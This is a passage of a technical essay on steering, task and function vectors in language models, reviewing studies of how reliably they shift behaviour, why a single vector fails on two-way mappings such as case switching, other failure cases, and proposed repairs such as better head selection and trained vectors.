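### An average gain that hides losses

All of these scores are averages, and a vector can raise an average while pushing many individual inputs the wrong way. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues measured how often this happens. They used 40 data sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour, for example whether it flatters the user or would accept correction, and the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. The vector is the mean difference between activations at the answer that shows the behaviour and at the answer that doesn't. For each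 question, they compared the model's scores (logits) for the two answers:

$$m = \text{logit}(y^+) - \text{logit}(y^-)$$

A vector that works should raise $m$ more as its strength increases. Tan and colleagues computed the slope of $m$ against strength separately for each question. The slope varied widely within every data set, and in several data sets it was negative for almost half of the questions.

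Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the measurement with Llama 2 7B on 36 of these behaviours. The average effect was positive for all seven kinds of prompt they used to extract the vectors, yet about a third of the test questions moved in the wrong direction, ranging from 3 per cent for the best behaviour to 50 per cent for the worst. The average effect doesn't show how many questions moved the wrong way. For example, if 67 questions out of 100 rise by 1.5 and the other 33 fall by 1, the average is still a gain of 0.68.

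A fall in $m$ does not always change the answer. If the model strongly prefers "No", it will still answer "No" after a small move in either direction, so fewer than a third of replies get worse. The questions are multiple-choice and the vectors were added at one layer, so the figures may not apply to detoxifying a paragraph.

Tan and colleagues found that part of the problem comes from the answer labels. They had balanced the data so that the wanted answer was equally often "A" and "B", or "Yes" and "No", but the vectors for some behaviours still worked much better when the wanted answer was "B", and others when it was "A". These vectors partly push the model towards a label. Behaviours that were easy to steer in one model also tended to be easy to steer in the other, which suggests that how easy a behaviour is to steer depends more on the behaviour and its examples than on the model.

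Braun and colleagues looked for the cause in the training pairs. They compared each pair's difference $d_i$ with the final vector and found that steering worked better, and backfired less often, when the differences pointed in similar directions. In the first three-number example above, the cosine similarity between each difference and the average is at least 0.90. In the second it is at most 0.32, although the two averages point in exactly the same direction. The second vector would probably steer poorly, but you couldn't tell that from its length and direction alone.

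They found a second predictor, which is how well the activations of positive and negative examples separate along the line between their averages. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) examines the same hypothesis. Anyone building an in-context vector could check both properties before using it, since this requires only the activations used to build the vector.

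Tan and colleagues also changed the system prompt or the user's message to encourage or discourage the behaviour. The vectors usually still worked, but less well on average, and they transferred best when the model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem because steering matters most when the model would otherwise behave differently.

This evidence does not show that prompts are more reliable, because neither study counted how often an instruction makes an individual answer worse. A comparison of vectors and prompts should report that figure for both.

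### What vectors offer that prompts do not

Besides taking up no room in the prompt, a vector adds little computation. Adding one at all 32 layers of Llama 2 7B takes about 131,000 additions per token, or about one part in 100,000 of the roughly 14 billion operations the model itself performs. Eshraghi and colleagues' test of whether to steer a token takes even less. The saving over prompting is large if the prompt would contain a hundred pairs of sentences, but small if it would be a one-line request for politeness. Tan and colleagues add that a vector can draw on more examples than the context window could hold.

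A vector's strength is adjustable, and a negative strength reverses its effect, so a single vector can make summaries gloomier or more cheerful by degrees. Prompt wording has no equivalent setting. In the results for small models, the vector also produced sentiment shifts that the prompt didn't. But the effect changes less smoothly with strength than this suggests, as the readability scores at strengths 1 and 2 show, and the best strength has to be found again for each property and model.

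Vectors may also work more reliably than prompts in long or hostile conversations. Subbiah and colleagues cite evidence that models drift from their instructions over a long exchange and that clever prompts can override those instructions, while a vector acts on every token regardless of what the user writes. Tan and colleagues cite an earlier finding that steering withstood adversarial attacks that broke both prompting and fine-tuning. None of the comparisons above tested long or hostile conversations, but reliability in them may be the best reason to prefer a vector for toxicity, since a user may be trying to defeat the control.

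The same directions can also be used for monitoring. In AxBench, the difference of means was the best method for detecting whether a passage expressed a concept, scoring 0.942, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A prompted language model scored 0.929. A vector that steers a model toward politeness only moderately well may still be useful for detecting, with little compute, when the model stops being polite.

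## Why one vector cannot hold a two-way mapping

A politeness vector pushes every text the same way, as intended, but other tasks need opposite changes for different inputs. In the prompt "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", the right answer is "d", because the task turns lowercase letters into capitals and capitals into lowercase. This is a two-way mapping, which combines a one-to-one mapping with its inverse. Dong and colleagues call it a bijection task. After ten demonstrations, Llama 7B switches case without error, but with a task vector in place of the demonstrations, it gets only about half of the letters right. Dong and colleagues predicted this failure from a theory of what a task vector is.

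### A task vector as one blended demonstration

The theory starts from what they call the linear combination conjecture. An injected task vector works like a single demonstration, and that demonstration is a weighted sum of the original ones. (In the version published in 2026, Dong and colleagues renamed it the "Task Vectors as Representative Demonstrations" conjecture.)

They derive it in a model much simpler than a language model. Every input $x_i$ and output $y_i$ is a list of $d$ numbers, and a matrix $W$ turns each input in a prompt into its output, $y_i = Wx_i$. The matrix changes from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer it from the demonstrations. The model has only linear attention layers, which leave out the softmax (the step that turns attention scores into positive shares adding up to 1). According to earlier work, the best one-layer model of this kind in effect estimates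 the matrix, up to a scale factor, as

$$W' = \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i^\top = YX^\top$$

where the columns of $X$ and $Y$ are the $n$ inputs and outputs. Its prediction for a query $x$ is $W'x = \sum_i (x_i \cdot x)\, y_i$. In other words, it adds up the demonstrated outputs and gives more weight to those whose inputs resemble the query.

Dong and colleagues then put a blank token between each input and its output to stand for the arrow. They prove that training can come to rest at settings where the first layer writes a weighted sum of all the demonstrations into each arrow. This sum has an input half, $X\beta$, and an output half, $Y\beta$, where $\beta$ is the list of weights. Small models that they trained learned weights with the same structure. Copying the last arrow's state into a prompt without demonstrations therefore gives the model something that looks like one demonstration, with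 input $X\beta$ and output $Y\beta$. The estimate becomes

$$W' = Y\beta\,(X\beta)^\top$$

There is some evidence of such blending in real language models. Dong and colleagues traced which attention links mattered most for the answer. At layer 10, each demonstrated output drew on its own input-output pair. At layer 12, the last arrow drew on all the outputs. Injection worked best at the next layer, 13. When they altered one demonstration at a time, the later ones changed the vector more, as their theory predicts for a model that reads from left to right. Wang and colleagues found that a function vector is close to a weighted sum over demonstrations, and that the heads usually attend more to recent examples.

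It is less clear that the vector is as useful as one demonstration. In the simplified model, its performance parallels that of one real example. In Llama 13B, a vector from ten demonstrations does about as well as one example on factual questions (68.8 against 69.5 per cent), but much better on translation (73.5 against 57.8) and on word forms such as plurals (85.2 against 56.2). These results weaken the conjecture but don't refute it, because a good blend of demonstrations could help more than a randomly chosen example.

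The theory also gives only a weak reason for a model to form the blend. In the simplified model, the blended arrows do not reduce the error on prompts. They help only if training deletes tokens at random, because they then serve as backup copies of the demonstrations. Dong and colleagues suggest that position encodings and normalisation disturb a language model's training in a similar way, but this is speculative.

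### The limit on a single demonstration

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. A rank-one matrix has the form $W = ab^\top$, so $Wx = (b \cdot x)\,a$. The input $x$ affects only the multiplier $b \cdot x$, so every output lies on the same line. The estimate from a single demonstration has this form, with $a = Y\beta$ and $b = X\beta$.

Suppose that a rank-one matrix turns $x$ into $y$ and also turns $y$ back into $x$, where neither is zero. Then

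$$y = Wx = (b \cdot x)\,a, \qquad x = Wy = (b \cdot y)\,a$$

Both are multiples of $a$, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying $W$ to both sides of this equation gives

$$x = Wy = cWx = cy = c^2x$$

so $c^2 = 1$, and either $y = x$ or $y = -x$. Both cases are possible, with $W = xx^\top/\lVert x\rVert^2$ for the first and its negative for the second. A rank-one matrix can therefore go both ways between two vectors only if they are identical or exact opposites.

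A small example shows what blending does. Let "a" be $(1, 0)$ and "A" be $(0, 1)$, and take the demonstrations "a → A" and "A → a". If the model keeps them apart, the estimate is the sum of two products, which has rank two and swaps the letters:

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

If it blends them with equal weights, the input and the output of the blended demonstration are both $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, and

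$$W' = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix turns either letter into $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14)$, which is equal parts "a" and "A". The model is left to toss a coin.

### The test on Llama 7B

Dong and colleagues built two-way tasks from ordinary ones and compared ten-demonstration prompting with a task vector. The table gives their measured accuracies in per cent. I calculated the last column, which is half the average of the two one-way vector accuracies.

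| Two-way task | Forward: prompt / vector | Backward: prompt / vector | Both ways: prompt / vector | Vector, if it guessed the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small letter ↔ capital | 100 / 91 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 55 | 48 |
| English ↔ French | 83 / 84 | 82 / 70 | 54 / 35 | 39 |
| English ↔ Italian | 84 / 78 | 82 / 74 | 70 / 47 | 38 |
| English ↔ Spanish | 92 / 88 | 89 / 75 | 64 / 43 | 41 |
| Present ↔ gerund (go, going) | 99 / 95 | 100 / 97 | 80 / 41 | 48 |
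| Present ↔ past (go, went) | 98 / 91 | 99 / 96 | 52 / 33 | 47 |
| Present ↔ participle (go, gone) | 82 / 82 | 94 / 65 | 55 / 33 | 37 |
| Singular ↔ plural | 88 / 78 | 94 / 89 | 76 / 51 | 42 |
| Copy a letter | – | – | 100 / 98 | – |
| Antonym | – | – | 83 / 73 | – |

Vectors do well on nearly every one-way task and badly on the first eight two-way tasks. In the case task, the model usually gives the right letter but does not reliably put it in the right case. Vectors also work on copying and antonyms, which Dong and colleagues match to the two exceptions in their proof, with copying as $y = x$ and antonyms as $y = -x$.

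The last column shows the expected accuracy if a vector held both directions but gave the model no way to choose between them. Half of the answers would be in the wrong direction, and the other half would be as accurate as those from the one-way vectors. This predicts an average of 42 per cent over the eight tasks, and the measured average is also 42. The match is partly luck, since the prediction for present and past is 14 points too high, but the assumption that the model guesses the direction describes the failure fairly well.

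Some of the rows are weak evidence about vectors, because prompting does badly on them too. After ten demonstrations, Llama gets 52 per cent on present and past together, although it gets 98 and 99 per cent on the separate directions. It would get 49 per cent by guessing the direction. The model has barely worked out the two-way task, so its vector could hardly contain it. Prompting does only a little better on French and the participle, at 54 and 55 per cent. The strongest evidence comes from switching case, gerunds and plurals, where prompting scores between 76 and 100 per cent and the vector loses 25 to 45 points.

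### The rank argument rules out too much

If real models were subject to the rank-one limit, task vectors would fail on one-way tasks as well, but the vector for capital letters is right 91 per cent of the time. Under the limit, blending "a → A" and "b → B" with equal weights gives a demonstration whose output is half "A" and half "B". The estimated matrix then maps both "a" and "b" to an equal mixture of "A" and "B". With ten demonstrations, every query would get the same mixture of ten outputs. The theory also allows the model to apply a non-linear function to the inputs, but the answer is still a multiple of $Y\beta$.

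Copying has the same problem, although it is supposed to be an exception. The proof covers only a single pair of vectors. The matrix that copies "A" turns every other letter into a multiple of "A", and copying 26 letters that point in independent directions takes a matrix of rank 26. The vector nevertheless copies 98 per cent of letters correctly. Dong and colleagues do not address this objection in the body of their paper, though they acknowledge that the conjecture may not fully describe in-context learning.

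The theory would allow one-way tasks if the vector determined only the case and the later layers got the letter from the query. But it would then allow switching case too. If lowercase is −1 and uppercase is +1, switching case is $y = -x$, which the proof allows. So the rank argument allows the task on which vectors fail if we make this assumption, and rules out tasks they perform well if we don't.

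Blending demonstrations can do harm even when rank is not limited. In the same notation, "a → A" is −1 → +1 and "B → b" is +1 → −1. With equal weights they average to 0 → 0, which contains no information about case. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 they nearly cancel. The blend is −0.2 → +0.2, and the estimated multiplier is −0.04, compared with −1 from a single unblended demonstration.

The linear model also differs from real ones in how it uses demonstrations. It gives more weight to examples whose inputs resemble the query, whereas Wang and colleagues found that function-vector heads give more weight to examples that make the task clear. They propose a different theoretical model, with softmax attention, perceptrons and a fixed list of possible tasks. It also produces a vector that is a weighted sum over the demonstrations, but this vector identifies the task, and the perceptrons can store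 the mapping. A single vector can therefore trigger "make it a capital" for all 26 letters, and the linear model's limit on rank no longer applies.

### A vector without a switch

A simpler explanation of the two-way failure is that the vector is the same for every query. Demonstrations such as "a → A" move the vector toward capitalizing, and demonstrations such as "B → b" move it toward lowercasing. The result lies between the two one-way vectors and doesn't indicate which task goes with which input. Similarly, blended task vectors made Llama 3 8B divide its probability between two tasks. Prompting avoids the problem because, when the model reads "D", it can still attend to the demonstrations that start with a capital.

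Antonyms fit this explanation without any assumption about embeddings. "Hot → cold" and "cold → hot" are both examples of giving the opposite, so the demonstrations all support one instruction, which the later layers can apply to either word. By the same logic, "switch the case" could also be one instruction, and it is not obvious why Llama's vector does not carry it. Perhaps "opposite" appeared so often in training that the model has a ready procedure for it, but has to assemble case switching from the demonstrations each time. If so, other symmetric relations with a familiar name should also fit in one vector.

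The way researchers extract the vector may also contribute. They take a task vector from the model's state at the arrow after a dummy query. If that query is "e", the state may already favour capitals, and the vector would then give the wrong case for "D". Wang and colleagues have evidence that the query matters in tasks of this kind. In most of their ambiguous tasks, replacing the demonstrations damaged the function vector much more than replacing the query did, but in the capitalisation tasks replacing the query did more damage.

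Scoring lowercase and uppercase queries separately would help to distinguish these possibilities. A vector that always capitalizes would get nearly all the lowercase queries right and none of the uppercase ones. A vector that balances the two tasks would get about half of each right. If the dummy query determines the direction, accuracy would be high when the dummy and real queries have the same case. The published results combine both directions into a single accuracy, which would be near 50 per cent under all three possibilities.

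### Why antonyms cannot be a fixed offset

Todd and colleagues also use antonyms to argue that a function vector is not a fixed offset between word embeddings, since each word in a pair is the opposite of the other. The same argument applies to any relation that, when applied repeatedly, eventually returns to the starting word.

If a relation returns to its starting point after $k$ steps and an offset $v$ represents it, then for every word $w$

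$$w + kv = w \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = 0$$

*Word2vec Conjecture and A Limitative Result* (2020) states this as a theorem about representing relations as added vectors. Its examples are the days of the week ($k = 7$), the months (12), the hours (24) and antonyms (2). Todd and colleagues' next-item and previous-item vectors can handle such cycles, and both considerably improved zero-shot accuracy in GPT-J and all three sizes of Llama 2.

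Offsets can work for one-way tasks. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023), a vector taken from a feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Medium made the right answer the model's top choice in 53.5 per cent of cases for capitalisation, 21.3 per cent for capital cities and 7.8 per cent for the past tense. Todd and colleagues note that such vectors work best in late layers, where function vectors have almost no effect.

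The two groups' results on two-way mappings are compatible because their arguments concern different mechanisms. One concerns an offset, which computes $y = x + v$, and the other a rank-one map, which computes $y = Wx$. Function vectors succeed on antonyms, which rules out an offset. Dong and colleagues observe that task vectors fail on case switching, as a rank-one map would, but other mechanisms would fail in the same way, so this is weaker support for a rank-one map. A vector that triggers one of the model's own procedures fits both results, provided that the model has a single procedure for antonyms and none that the vector can reach for switching case.

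The groups disagree about why antonyms work. A rank-one map would require the vector for "cold" to be the exact opposite of the vector for "hot". That is doubtful, because the two words occur in similar contexts and word embeddings usually place such words close together. Todd and colleagues do not need this assumption, because they propose that the vector triggers non-linear computation in later layers.

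### Injecting several vectors

If one vector has the same effect as one demonstration, adding more vectors should help as much as adding more demonstrations. Dong and colleagues tested this on Llama 13B using prompts with one to four demonstrations. A prompt with $N$ demonstrations has $N + 1$ arrows, counting the one after the query. They wrote $N + 1$ separate prompts of ten demonstrations, took a task vector from each, and replaced the state at each arrow with a different one of these vectors. The standard method replaces only the state at the last arrow. The table gives percentage accuracy on two-way tasks.

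| Demonstrations in the prompt | Prompt alone | One vector, at the last arrow | A vector at every arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3 | 50.7 | – |
| 1 | 44.8 | 60.4 | 61.8 |
| 2 | 56.5 | 62.4 | 64.5 |
| 3 | 62.2 | 66.5 | 68.1 |
| 4 | 67.2 | 70.4 | 72.5 |

The extra vectors add between 1.3 and 2.1 points, which is about as much as results vary between runs. The gain appears in all four rows, so it is probably real, but it is much smaller than the 15.6 points that a single vector adds to a prompt with one demonstration. Across five groups of tasks and four prompt lengths, the method scores higher than the standard one in 14 of 20 comparisons, although Dong and colleagues describe it as consistently better. The six exceptions are all in translation and word forms.

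Either explanation could account for the small gain. If the limit is rank, each new vector helps only if it points in a new direction, and vectors for the same task tend to cluster, so the second may mostly repeat the first. If the vectors lack a switch, adding more of them cannot create one, and any improvement would come from a clearer signal about the task in general.

A more direct remedy would be to keep the two one-way vectors separate and choose between them based on the query. If the choice were always right, accuracy in Llama 7B would be the average of the two one-way results. That would be 95 per cent for switching case, compared with 55 for the single vector, and about 94 for switching between present and past tense, where even ten demonstrations reach only 52. Choosing the direction is easy for letter case, but harder for a verb such as "put", whose present and past are the same,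 or for a word that exists in both English and French.

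## Other tasks on which a single vector fails, and attempted repairs

Case switching is a clear failure of the vector, because Llama 7B does the task perfectly after ten demonstrations. Other failures are harder to interpret, because the model may be unable to do the task at all, the researchers may have chosen unsuitable attention heads, or the model may respond weakly to any vector of that kind. The table sorts the reported cases by cause and gives a check for each.

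| What goes wrong | Reported case | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't do the task from examples | Picking the alphabetically first word in a list (GPT-J, Llama 2 13B) | Ten demonstrations do no better than guessing |
| The model can do the task, but the extracted vector does little | Naming an athlete's sport (GPT-J) | A stronger, differently built or trained vector may work |
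| The answer has several parts | A different operation for each word in a list (Gemma 3, Qwen3) | The first part is right and the later parts are wrong |
| The facts are in the examples | Partial orders such as divisibility (evidence from prompting only) | New examples change the right answer to the same query |
| The task depends on exact numbers | Linear regression (small transformers) | Answers are off by an amount that grows with the input |
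| The model responds weakly to the method | Function vectors in some of 36 open models | Most tasks fail in this model and work in others |

### Tasks the model cannot do

Todd and colleagues measured GPT-J's accuracy with demonstrations on 52 tasks and evaluated function vectors on 40 of them, leaving out tasks on which GPT-J did poorly. GPT-J and Llama 2 13B did no better than chance at picking the alphabetically first word in a list, and Llama 2 13B couldn't capitalise the second letter of a word.

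Extraction would still produce a vector for such a task, but the vector would probably represent a different task. The method averages only over prompts on which the model ranks the right answer first. If GPT-J picks words at random from lists of five, it is right on about a fifth of the prompts, and the average over those prompts would represent something like "pick a word from the list". Injecting that vector could exactly reproduce GPT-J's performance with demonstrations, so a researcher who looked only at the share of performance recovered would record a perfect result.

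The remedy is to compare the model's accuracy when given demonstrations with the accuracy of guessing before extracting a vector. Guessing from a list of n items is right 1/n of the time. For a task with fixed labels, the accuracy of guessing is the share of the most common label, so always answering "positive" gets half of a balanced set of film reviews right. A larger or newer model may pass this check on a task where GPT-J fails it.

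### Tasks the model can do while the vector does little

In GPT-J, function vectors worked on most of the 18 tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt. The exceptions include putting a capitalised word into lower case, naming an athlete's sport, finding a synonym, and judging whether a film review is positive or negative. GPT-J does better than guessing on all of these with ten demonstrations in the prompt. Todd and colleagues do not explain why the vectors had so little effect.

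The sports vector decodes to basketball, football, soccer, baseball and tennis, and the film-review vector to "positive", "negative" and "neutral". Both lists fit their tasks as well as the list of cities fits the country-to-capital vector, which is right on 83 per cent of queries. These two vectors fail even though they decode to sensible words, and Nadaf found vectors that work but decode to nonsense, so the decoded words are a poor check on whether a vector works. The two vectors may contain the set of allowed answers but not the instruction to choose among them based on the query.

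The vector's effect may also be too weak, as it was when GPT-J failed to translate "wolf" into French. Todd and colleagues found that the vector made the right first token about 540 times more probable in that case, but this was still not enough. Measuring the same change in probability for the sports vector would show whether it moves GPT-J towards the right sport or only towards sports in general.

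Another possible cause is the choice of heads, which Todd and colleagues rank by their average effect over 18 tasks. A head that raises the probability of the right answer by 0.2 on film reviews and does nothing on the other 17 tasks would average 0.011. That is far below the 0.053 of the strongest head in GPT-J, so it may well miss the top ten. Ranking the heads separately for each task would identify it.

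The synonym task is scored harshly, because most words have several synonyms and the data set accepts only one. Todd and colleagues pair "spirited" with "fiery", so a vector that made GPT-J answer "lively" would get no credit. But the vector for this task decodes to "edible", "adjective", "noun", "slang" and "caster", which suggests that the vector itself is also weak.

### Answers with several parts

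Li and colleagues' mixed tasks need a different operation for each word. On these tasks, a vector injected once mostly produces only the first part of the answer. Scoring the whole answer gives zero, but scoring each word separately shows this cause of the failure.

Some failures on compound tasks come from a weakness in one of the steps, as with the weak French vector in Llama 2 70B. Similarly, the past-tense vector in GPT-J does about as badly on single words as on the last word of a list, so its low score on lists is not evidence that a single vector can't encode both selecting a word and changing it.

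The plural task is better evidence that combining the steps reduces accuracy. The vector's accuracy falls from 47 per cent on single words to 28 per cent on lists. If we count only the list queries that GPT-J gets right with demonstrations, accuracy on lists is still at most 31 per cent.

### Relations among the examples

In the tasks discussed so far, the demonstrations identify a rule and the query supplies everything else. In other tasks, the demonstrations also contain facts needed to answer the query. Suppose a prompt says that Ana is an ancestor of Ben and Ben is an ancestor of Cleo, then asks whether Ana is an ancestor of Cleo. The model needs both the rule that an ancestor's ancestor is also an ancestor and the two facts about this family. If each prompt used for extraction describes a different family, the averaged vector keeps the rule but not the facts about any particular family.

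*Assessing the Limits of In-Context Learning beyond Functions using Partially Ordered Relation* (Dutta, Ansari and Das, 2025) tested models on partial orders. In a partial order, if A comes before B and B comes before C, then A comes before C. Two different things can't each come before the other, and some pairs may be unrelated. Divisibility is an example: 2 comes before 6 because it divides 6, while 4 and 6 are unrelated because neither divides the other. "Less than" is a simpler case in which every pair of different numbers is related.

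Their prompts state the properties of the relation and then list its direct links among the numbers up to $k$. They omit links that the model can infer from others, so a prompt on divisibility would include 2 and 4, and 4 and 12, but not 2 and 12. The model must then answer true or false for pairs that include at least one of the next $c$ numbers. With $k = 20$ and $c = 10$, a prompt on "less than" contains 19 examples, from 1 < 2 to 19 < 20, and the model judges 50 pairs that each contain a number from 21 to 30.

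Dutta and colleagues tested five open models (Gemma 2, Llama 3, Mathstral, Phi-3 and a mathematical version of Qwen2) with $k$ and $c$ up to 150, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini with up to 75. In the open models, adding examples of "less than" left accuracy unchanged or slightly lower. On divisibility, accuracy rose only at first in Llama 3, Mathstral and Phi-3. In GPT-3.5 Turbo it rose until about 40 examples and then levelled off. Models did much worse on "less than" when the numbers were in binary, although this does not change which number is smaller. This suggests the models rely more on what they already know about decimal numbers than on the examples.

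The plateaus are less informative than they look because each point on the curves is an average over all prompts up to that length, which makes a late improvement appear small. For example, if a model scored 50 per cent on the first 100 prompt lengths and 100 per cent on the next 50, the curve would end at only 67 per cent.

The examples also don't fully determine the answers. *Identifiability and Order-Dimension Limits of In-Context Learning on Partial Orders*, a 2026 paper, distinguishes missing evidence from evidence that two things are unrelated. The examples in Dutta and colleagues' prompts include only pairs for which the relation holds. If a list of links doesn't connect 4 and 6, they may be unrelated or the list may be incomplete, and a model can't determine which unless the prompt specifies that the list is complete.

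The 2026 paper also notes that a partial order may need several ordering coordinates. For example, to represent divisibility, the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6 can have the coordinates (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), which count their factors of 2 and 3. One of these numbers divides another if neither of its coordinates is larger than the other number's. A single coordinate would put 2 and 3 in order, although neither divides the other. This does not rule out a single steering vector, because a vector with thousands of entries has room for many coordinates.

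Dutta and colleagues explain the plateaus with a theory that in-context learning is a limited form of optimisation, and they cite an analysis of the models' outputs as task vectors in support. However, their accuracy results come from prompting. These results are evidence that models gain little from more examples of these relations, but they don't show a vector failing where a prompt succeeds.

To show that, a researcher would need to find an open model that handles the relation well with examples, then replace the examples with a vector. "Less than" would be an easy case, since the vector would only have to trigger a comparison the model can already make. An invented order would be harder, because its links exist only in the prompt.

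### Numerical tasks

Linear regression in context is a similar problem with numbers. Each prompt gives pairs of an input $x$ and an output $y = w \cdot x$, and the model has to infer the weights $w$ and apply them to a new input. The weights change from prompt to prompt, so the model can't have learned a procedure for each set in advance, as it has for antonyms, and a vector would have to encode the weights themselves.

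It would also have to carry them accurately. Antonyms tolerate a somewhat inaccurate vector, because "cold" remains the top answer as long as no other word overtakes it. If a vector holds $w + \delta$ instead of $w$, every prediction is wrong by

$$(w + \delta) \cdot x - w \cdot x = \delta \cdot x$$

and the error grows with the size of the input.

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* looked for such vectors in small transformers trained from scratch on linear regression. A task vector appeared only in the second-to-last layer of shallow models, and deeper models had none. A deeper model can spread the calculation over more layers, and ordinary training doesn't reward it for collecting the result in one place. Lack of room can't be the reason, since a deeper model of the same width has an equally large residual stream.

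Adding a term to the training loss strengthened the vector. This shows that a transformer can learn to put a numerical task into one vector, but the method changes the model, so it doesn't help steer an existing one. These models are also tiny and trained only on regression problems, so the result may not carry over to language models.

### Models that respond weakly

Some failures depend on the model more than on the task. For example, the vector for putting the last word of a list into the past tense works in Llama 2 70B but mostly fails in Llama 2 13B and GPT-J, although all three models do the task well when given demonstrations.

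*Steering off Course* measured this variation most broadly. At standard settings, function vectors matched the accuracy a model reaches with five demonstrations in 12 per cent of model-task combinations. A search over layers, strengths and numbers of heads raised this to 28 per cent, and task vectors reached 16 per cent. For a model with 32 layers, the search covers up to 2,048 settings scored on 50 word pairs, so the best result is partly luck and the real success rate is probably lower.

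Translation out of English was hard to steer in many models, and it worked better with 64 or 128 attention heads than with 32 or fewer. Translation into English, factual questions and word forms needed fewer heads. Instruction-tuned models responded better than base models to function vectors but worse to task vectors. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. A failure with one kind of vector is therefore only weak evidence that the other kind will fail.

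The researchers could not explain these differences. They found no pattern in the models' numbers of layers and heads, vocabulary sizes, activation functions or context lengths. Gemma 2 9B, which its developers had trained to imitate a larger model, also behaved unusually in another of their tests. The researchers suspect that training data matters, but they couldn't run controlled experiments to check this. For now, the only way to know whether a vector will work in a given model is to try it.

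### Choosing better heads

A repair that builds the vector from more heads and adds it more strongly still adds a single vector at a single place. It also gives up Todd and colleagues' claim that a small set of heads carries the task.

Finding the right heads is expensive. To rank GPT-J's 448 heads, the original method replaces one head at a time on 25 prompts for each of 18 tasks, which takes about 200,000 runs of the model. Llama 2 70B has 5,120 heads. Attribution patching replaces all these runs with an estimate. It computes the gradient of the right answer's probability with respect to each head's output, then multiplies it by the change that the replacement would make:

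$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) \approx \nabla_{a_{\ell j}} f(\tilde p)[y] \cdot \big(\bar a_{\ell j} - a_{\ell j}(\tilde p)\big)$$

One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every head at once, so GPT-J would need only about 450 of each. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) uses this method to rank heads on 200 prompts that demonstrate abstract patterns.

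The estimate assumes that the probability changes linearly, which is often false. Suppose the model gives the right answer a score $z$ and a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-z})$. At $z = -6$, the probability and its slope are both about 0.0025. If a head would raise $z$ by 6, the estimated gain is 0.015, but the real gain is 0.4975. The method can therefore underrate a head that would greatly improve a task the model is far from performing. The search takes less compute with this method, but there is no reason to expect better vectors from it than from the exact ranking.

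A ranking that takes little compute can also pick useless heads. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) compared a ranking by the raw size of each head's output with one that first subtracts a baseline. The two rankings shared only five or six of their top ten heads. With the raw ranking, the vector for capitals in Gemma 2 2B scored zero at every strength, because heads whose outputs are large for reasons unrelated to the task ranked high.

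### Injecting in several places

In GPT-J, one of the ten heads whose outputs are summed to form the function vector is in layer 24, so injecting the sum at layer 9 adds that head's output 15 layers early. The layers in between then receive an input they normally would not. A natural alternative is to add each head's output at that head's own layer.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* tested this on zero-shot prompts. Injecting each vector at its own head scored 0.570 on average, compared with 0.442 for the sum, over 72 paired comparisons that varied the task, the choice of heads and the way of building the vectors. Todd and colleagues had found no overall advantage in GPT-J. The models differ, and the strength of injection may also matter, since Todd and colleagues added the outputs at their natural size.

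This repair replaces the single vector with a separate vector for each head, injected in several layers. But the set stays the same for every query and throughout the answer, so it can't match the direction of a mapping to the query or switch to the second part of a mixed task. Dong and colleagues also gained little from using several vectors on two-way tasks.

### Training the vector

Instead of extracting a vector, researchers can train one. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* takes this approach. In its simplest form, training adjusts the vector's numbers until the model gives the right answers with the vector added:

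$$v^* = \arg\min_v \sum_{(x,y)} -\log f(x \mid h_\ell := h_\ell + v)[y]$$

The model's weights stay fixed. The researchers also tested answers longer than one word, using a data set of questions that each offer a short-sighted choice and one with better long-term rewards. They trained a vector to make the model favour the short-sighted choice, injected it at the middle layer, and had a language model rate the written answers out of ten. They report promising results, though this task is more like changing a model's style than producing antonyms, because one disposition applies to the whole answer.

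When an extracted vector works, that is evidence that the model forms that representation when it reads demonstrations. A trained vector is still a single vector, but it doesn't provide this evidence, because it can work even if the model never forms anything like it. Training may also capture the answer format more than the task. When the researchers applied a vector trained on one task to others, transfer depended on how much the tasks' label words overlapped.

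A researcher could combine extraction and training by keeping each attention head's average output on demonstrations and training only a weight for each head. In GPT-J, this means learning 448 numbers instead of the 4,096 in a freely trained vector, and the result can only be a weighted sum of those outputs. Success would therefore be better evidence about the model's own representation than success with a freely trained vector.

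Another choice is what to train the vector towards. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) proposes alignment between distributions as the standard. One way to write such a criterion is to minimise the difference between the model's probabilities after demonstrations $S$ and its probabilities with only the vector:

$$v^* = \arg\min_v \sum_x \mathrm{KL}\big(f([S, x]) \,\big\|\, f(x \mid h_\ell := h_\ell + v)\big)$$

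Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the model gives "light" a probability of 0.7 after the antonym demonstrations, a vector that produces 0.7 is better by this standard than one that produces 0.4, although both may make "light" the top answer. Matching the model's probabilities copies its mistakes, so it can't teach a task that the model fails even with demonstrations, but training on correct answers might. For answers longer than one token, the probabilities at each position depend on the tokens before it, so a match on the first token doesn't guarantee a match on the rest.

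Training a vector can also help show why an extracted one failed. If training finds a single vector that makes GPT-J name the right sport, the extraction method was at fault. If no trained vector works, although demonstrations do, one vector at that place is probably not enough. In Llama 7B, a trained vector that switched case correctly in both directions on letters outside its training set would mean that the model has a procedure for switching case and that the extracted vector failed to trigger it.
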